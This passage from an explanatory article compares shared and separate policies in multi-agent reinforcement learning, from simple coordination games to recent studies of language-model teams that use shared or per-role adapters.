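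With separate policies, the first half can always choose 0 and the second half 1, so the team always scores. With a shared policy, every agent chooses 1 with the same probability p. The probability of the first winning arrangement is (1 − p)^(N/2) × p^(N/2), and the second has the same probability, so the team scores with probability

2[p(1 − p)]^(N/2)

The product p(1 − p) is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The probability of success is therefore at most 2/4^(N/2), or 2/2^N, which is 1/8 for four agents and about one in 524,000 for twenty.

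Much of this collapse comes from assigning agents to halves in advance. If any even split counted, four agents would succeed up to 3/8 of the time and twenty agents up to about 18% of the time. Agents that get several tries can also do better. Two identical robots that meet in a narrow passage may both move or both wait, but once one happens to move while the other waits, they see different things and can act differently. If each robot is equally likely to move or wait on every try, the chance that they are still stuck after five tries is 1/32.

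### Numbers and roles

The usual remedy is to add the agent's number to its observation. One set of parameters can then contain the rule "choose 0 if your number is in the first half, otherwise choose 1", which succeeds every time. In a team of language models, an instruction such as "you are the checker" serves the same purpose.

Giving each agent an identity allows a shared network to treat agents differently, but the network still has to learn how. Christianos and colleagues tested this with ten simulated agents that each had to move to a landmark of their own colour. The agents could not see their own colours, so a shared policy could tell them apart only by their assigned numbers. The task was easy for agents with separate networks. A shared network given the agents' numbers did much worse with as few as three colours, and enlarging it in proportion to the number of colours did not solve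 the problem. Christianos and colleagues found that each agent's updates to the shared parameters tended to overwrite what other agents needed.

Numbering the agents also makes it harder for new agents to use the shared policy, which is one of the advantages of sharing. A policy trained on robots 1 to 10 has learned nothing about what "robot 11" should do. A role such as "cook" is more useful because a new cook can use the policy immediately, but somebody has to decide what the roles are.

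An *adapter* is a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) argues that when language-model agents share a single adapter, they explore only symmetric behaviour, and the updates for their different roles average out. Its method gives each agent its own adapter but keeps a single team reward.

### Separate policies can clash

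Separate policies also have a problem, because each agent learns while the others are changing. In another example from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each draw a random number around their own adjustable average, and the team's reward is the product of the two numbers. The averages start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06.

The first agent can improve the reward by raising its average, and the second by lowering its own. If only one moves its average by 1, the expected reward rises to about 0.19. If both do so at once, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.56. This could not happen with a shared policy, because the two averages would be equal and the product of two equal numbers is never negative.

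Kuba and colleagues therefore update the agents one at a time. After the first has moved to 0.75, the second does better by moving up to 1.25, which raises the expected reward to 0.94. They prove that the theoretical version of this method never makes the team worse, and their practical versions outperformed several standard methods on simulated robots and StarCraft.

### Sharing within groups

Designers can also share a policy among similar agents only. Christianos and colleagues give the example of robots running a restaurant. Every cook has to learn to chop, so the cooks should learn together, but cooks and waiters have almost nothing in common. Their method finds such groups before the main training begins:

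1. All the agents act at random, and the system records what each one observes, does and receives as a reward.
2. One network converts each agent's number into a short code. A second network uses the code, together with the agent's observation and action, to predict its next observation and reward.
3. A clustering method groups agents with similar codes.
4. Each group trains its own shared policy.

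The code describes how an agent differs from the others, because the second network already has the observation and the action. This stage needs far less data than reinforcement learning usually does. The method could earn higher rewards than full sharing or no sharing, and it worked with 200 agents of four types.

The method separates agents by the tasks they face, so it cannot separate identical agents that need to divide up a single task. In the half-and-half game, for example, all the agents have the same observations and rewards, so the method would put them in one group, although they need two policies.

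Other methods keep one network but let agents use different parts of it. *Adaptive parameter sharing for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2023) assigns each type of agent its own region of a shared network, without adding parameters. For language models that search for evidence, *ExRole* (2026) infers roles from records of earlier teamwork, then uses each agent's role to select parts of a shared adapter.

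Related evidence comes from training one language model on eight tasks. *The Parts Are Greater Than the Sum* (2026) reports that two adapters, each shared by a group of compatible tasks, worked better than eight small ones with the same total size. The choice of groups probably matters too. Two adapters scored 41.1 when the paper's method chose both the groups and the training order, and 36.5 when both were chosen at random.

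### Measuring differences and merging policies

A designer who is unsure whether agents need separate policies can train them separately and measure how differently they act on the same observations. The observations must match because robots in different streets will act differently even if they run the same policy. If one robot turns right 90% of the time at a given view and another does so 30% of the time, the difference is 0.6. An average difference near zero over many typical views would suggest that the robots have learned the same behaviour and could share a policy. A large difference is harder to interpret because it may reflect useful specialisation or just chance in training.

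The simplest way to combine two trained policies is to average their parameters, but this can fail because policies that behave similarly can have very different parameters. Suppose a tiny policy multiplies its observation by u and then by v. Its output equals the observation when u = v = 1, and also when u = v = −1. Averaging these two policies gives u = v = 0, so the output is always zero.

Averaging is safer when both policies started from the same parameters and have not moved far from them. In *federated learning*, copies of a model train separately for a short time, a server averages their parameters, and every copy starts again from the average. But if one policy has learned to pass an obstacle on the left and the other on the right, the merged policy may still drive straight at it.

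### Shared and separate adapters in language-model teams

The most detailed recent comparison comes from Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*. They trained three kinds of team on mathematics and programming problems, using Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters:

- In the *evaluator loop*, a generator answers and an evaluator either accepts the answer or sends it back for revision.
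- In *voting*, three voters answer independently and an aggregator produces the final answer.
- In the *worker team*, an orchestrator makes a plan, three workers attempt the problem, and a synthesizer writes the final answer.

All roles in a team received the same reward, which depended only on whether the final answer was correct. In the shared version, all roles used the same adapter. In the separate version, each role had its own adapter, so the three voters still shared one. The table shows the accuracy of the separate version minus that of the shared version, in percentage points. The "best" columns compare the highest accuracy each version reached in its first 300 training steps, and the "last" column compares them at the last step where the researchers tested both.

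| Team | Model size (billions) | Maths, best | Maths, last | Programming, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator loop | 0.6 | +10.1 | +8.6 | +2.1 |
| Evaluator loop | 1.7 | +7.1 | +2.0 | +6.5 |
| Evaluator loop | 4 | +9.4 | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Voting | 0.6 | +0.3 | −2.3 | +1.4 |
| Voting | 1.7 | +4.4 | −5.8 | +2.2 |
| Voting | 4 | +8.8 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Worker team | 0.6 | +4.5 | +1.1 | +1.3 |
| Worker team | 1.7 | +3.1 | −1.6 | +2.8 |
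| Worker team | 4 | −1.7 | −9.1 | +2.3 |

Separate adapters reached a higher best score in 16 of 18 comparisons. The researchers treat differences below about 2 points as ties, which leaves 13 wins for separate adapters, one for sharing and four ties. The win for sharing is doubtful because the separate run ended early, and at similar points in training the two versions differed by only 1.8 points.

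However, sharing was ahead in five of the nine mathematics comparisons by the last common test. This is the opposite of the simple model's prediction that separate policies gain from longer training. Zeng and colleagues traced both the slow start of the shared adapters and the later decline of the separate ones to details of the training procedure.

### One role can dominate the shared gradient

The shared adapters learned slowly in part because one role had too much influence on them. On mathematics problems, in the voting team with 1.7 billion parameters, the aggregator's outputs averaged 163 tokens and the voters' averaged 2,241. Training averaged the loss over the tokens in each output, so an aggregator token counted about 14 times as much as a voter token. The aggregator wrote only a quarter of the outputs but supplied 76–90% of the gradient, or 91–96% with 4 billion parameters. On programming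 problems, where the two roles' outputs were about equally long, its share was 15–33%.

The aggregator's gradient was just as dominant with separate adapters, but it changed only the aggregator. With a shared adapter, it also changed the model that solved the problems.

The researchers then weighted each role's loss by the average length of its outputs. The shared adapter made 90% of the expected gain in 136 steps instead of 281, and its best accuracy was 49.2%, close to the separate adapters' 50.9%. Much of the apparent disadvantage of sharing therefore came from a loss weighting that designers could easily overlook. But the reweighted adapter's accuracy fell to 34.7% by step 300, so faster learning brought the same instability that the separate adapters had shown.

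The separate adapters' decline seems to come from how often training updated them. Each training step updated the voters' adapter three times, once for each voter, and the aggregator's adapter once. Accuracy fell from 50.9% at step 190 to 40.7% at step 300. When the researchers combined the voters' three updates into one, accuracy reached 60.9% in a longer run and was still 58.9% at the end. This change raised the best score by 10 points, about as much as the largest gap in the table between shared and separate adapters. Each version ran only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

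### A single model in every role

Zeng and colleagues also trained one adapter to solve problems alone, then used it in every role of an untrained team. This team matched or beat the trained voting and worker teams, whether their adapters were shared or separate. For example, the worker team with 4 billion parameters scored 76.1% in mathematics with the solo-trained adapter, 69.6% with a shared adapter trained in the team and 67.9% with separate adapters. One policy can evidently serve several roles well if its training concentrates on the hard part of the job.

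Only the evaluator loop with separate adapters did better than this, in mathematics at all three model sizes and in programming at the two smaller ones. Its two roles had learned to work together. The evaluator sent back answers that had hit the length limit, and the generator learned to finish its first attempt mainly when the answer was likely to be right. With 4 billion parameters, 40% of first attempts and 75% of final answers were correct, compared with 61% and 68% in the shared version.

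Some of this gain came from having more room to write. When the researchers tripled the length limit for the solo-trained model of that size, it scored 76.3% with one answer, about the same as the evaluator loop's best score of 75.2%.

### Searching and answering

*Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (Park, Cho and Lee, 2026) splits question answering between a searcher that collects documents and a generator that answers from them, and rewards each separately. The searcher earns 1 if the documents are sufficient and the generator attempts an answer. The generator earns 1 for a correct answer when the documents are sufficient, or for declining to answer when they are not. A program makes these judgements, mainly by checking whether the known answer appears in the text.

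The researchers compared one shared adapter with two separate ones, each half the size of the shared one. With Qwen3-8B, the shared adapter was slightly ahead early in training, but the separate adapters overtook it and their lead grew. Over seven sets of questions, the separate adapters averaged 46.6% and the shared one 45.2%. With Qwen2.5-7B, the separate adapters averaged 39.8% and the shared one 38.5%.

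Park and colleagues suggest that the two roles learn from each other at first and interfere later. This fits the simple model, but the learning rates also differed. In the Qwen3-8B test, the shared adapter's learning rate was five times the separate searcher's, which could explain the shared adapter's early lead. The number of trainable parameters may have mattered more than sharing. When the researchers trained all the parameters of a single shared model, it averaged 47.2% with Qwen3-8B and 42.3% with Qwen2.5-7B, higher than the separate adapters in both cases.

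Results from other tests differ on how much separation helps. *UnityMAS-O* compared a search team running on one 3-billion-parameter model with the same team running on four such models. The single model learned a little more slowly but scored almost the same (0.522 compared with 0.529). In *Multi²* (2026), giving each role its own adapter raised all five reported scores by between 6 and 25 points.

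### When each teacher knows one role

These results matter for teams whose teachers specialise. Suppose one person judges the voters' solutions and another judges the aggregator's choices. If both roles share an adapter and training uses the same averaging as in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the length of each role's outputs would in effect determine how much each teacher's feedback counts. The aggregator's teacher could then have most of the influence over how the model solves problems, even though she never looks at a solution.

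Separate adapters would limit each teacher's influence to her own role, but if both roles made the same arithmetic error, each teacher would have to correct it separately. Roles whose teachers usually want compatible changes could share an adapter, as in the experiment with groups of tasks.

None of these comparisons used human teachers who each judged a single role. Park and colleagues' experiment is the closest, because each role had its own automatic judge. It also suggests that specialists should not judge their roles in isolation. When the researchers rewarded the searcher only for finding sufficient documents, whether or not the generator would use them, the average score with Qwen3-8B fell by 2.2 points. Rewarding the searcher only for the correctness of the final answer lowered the score by 1.6 points. A search specialist who doesn't see what the answering agent does with the results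 might likewise reward thorough results that the agent cannot yet use.
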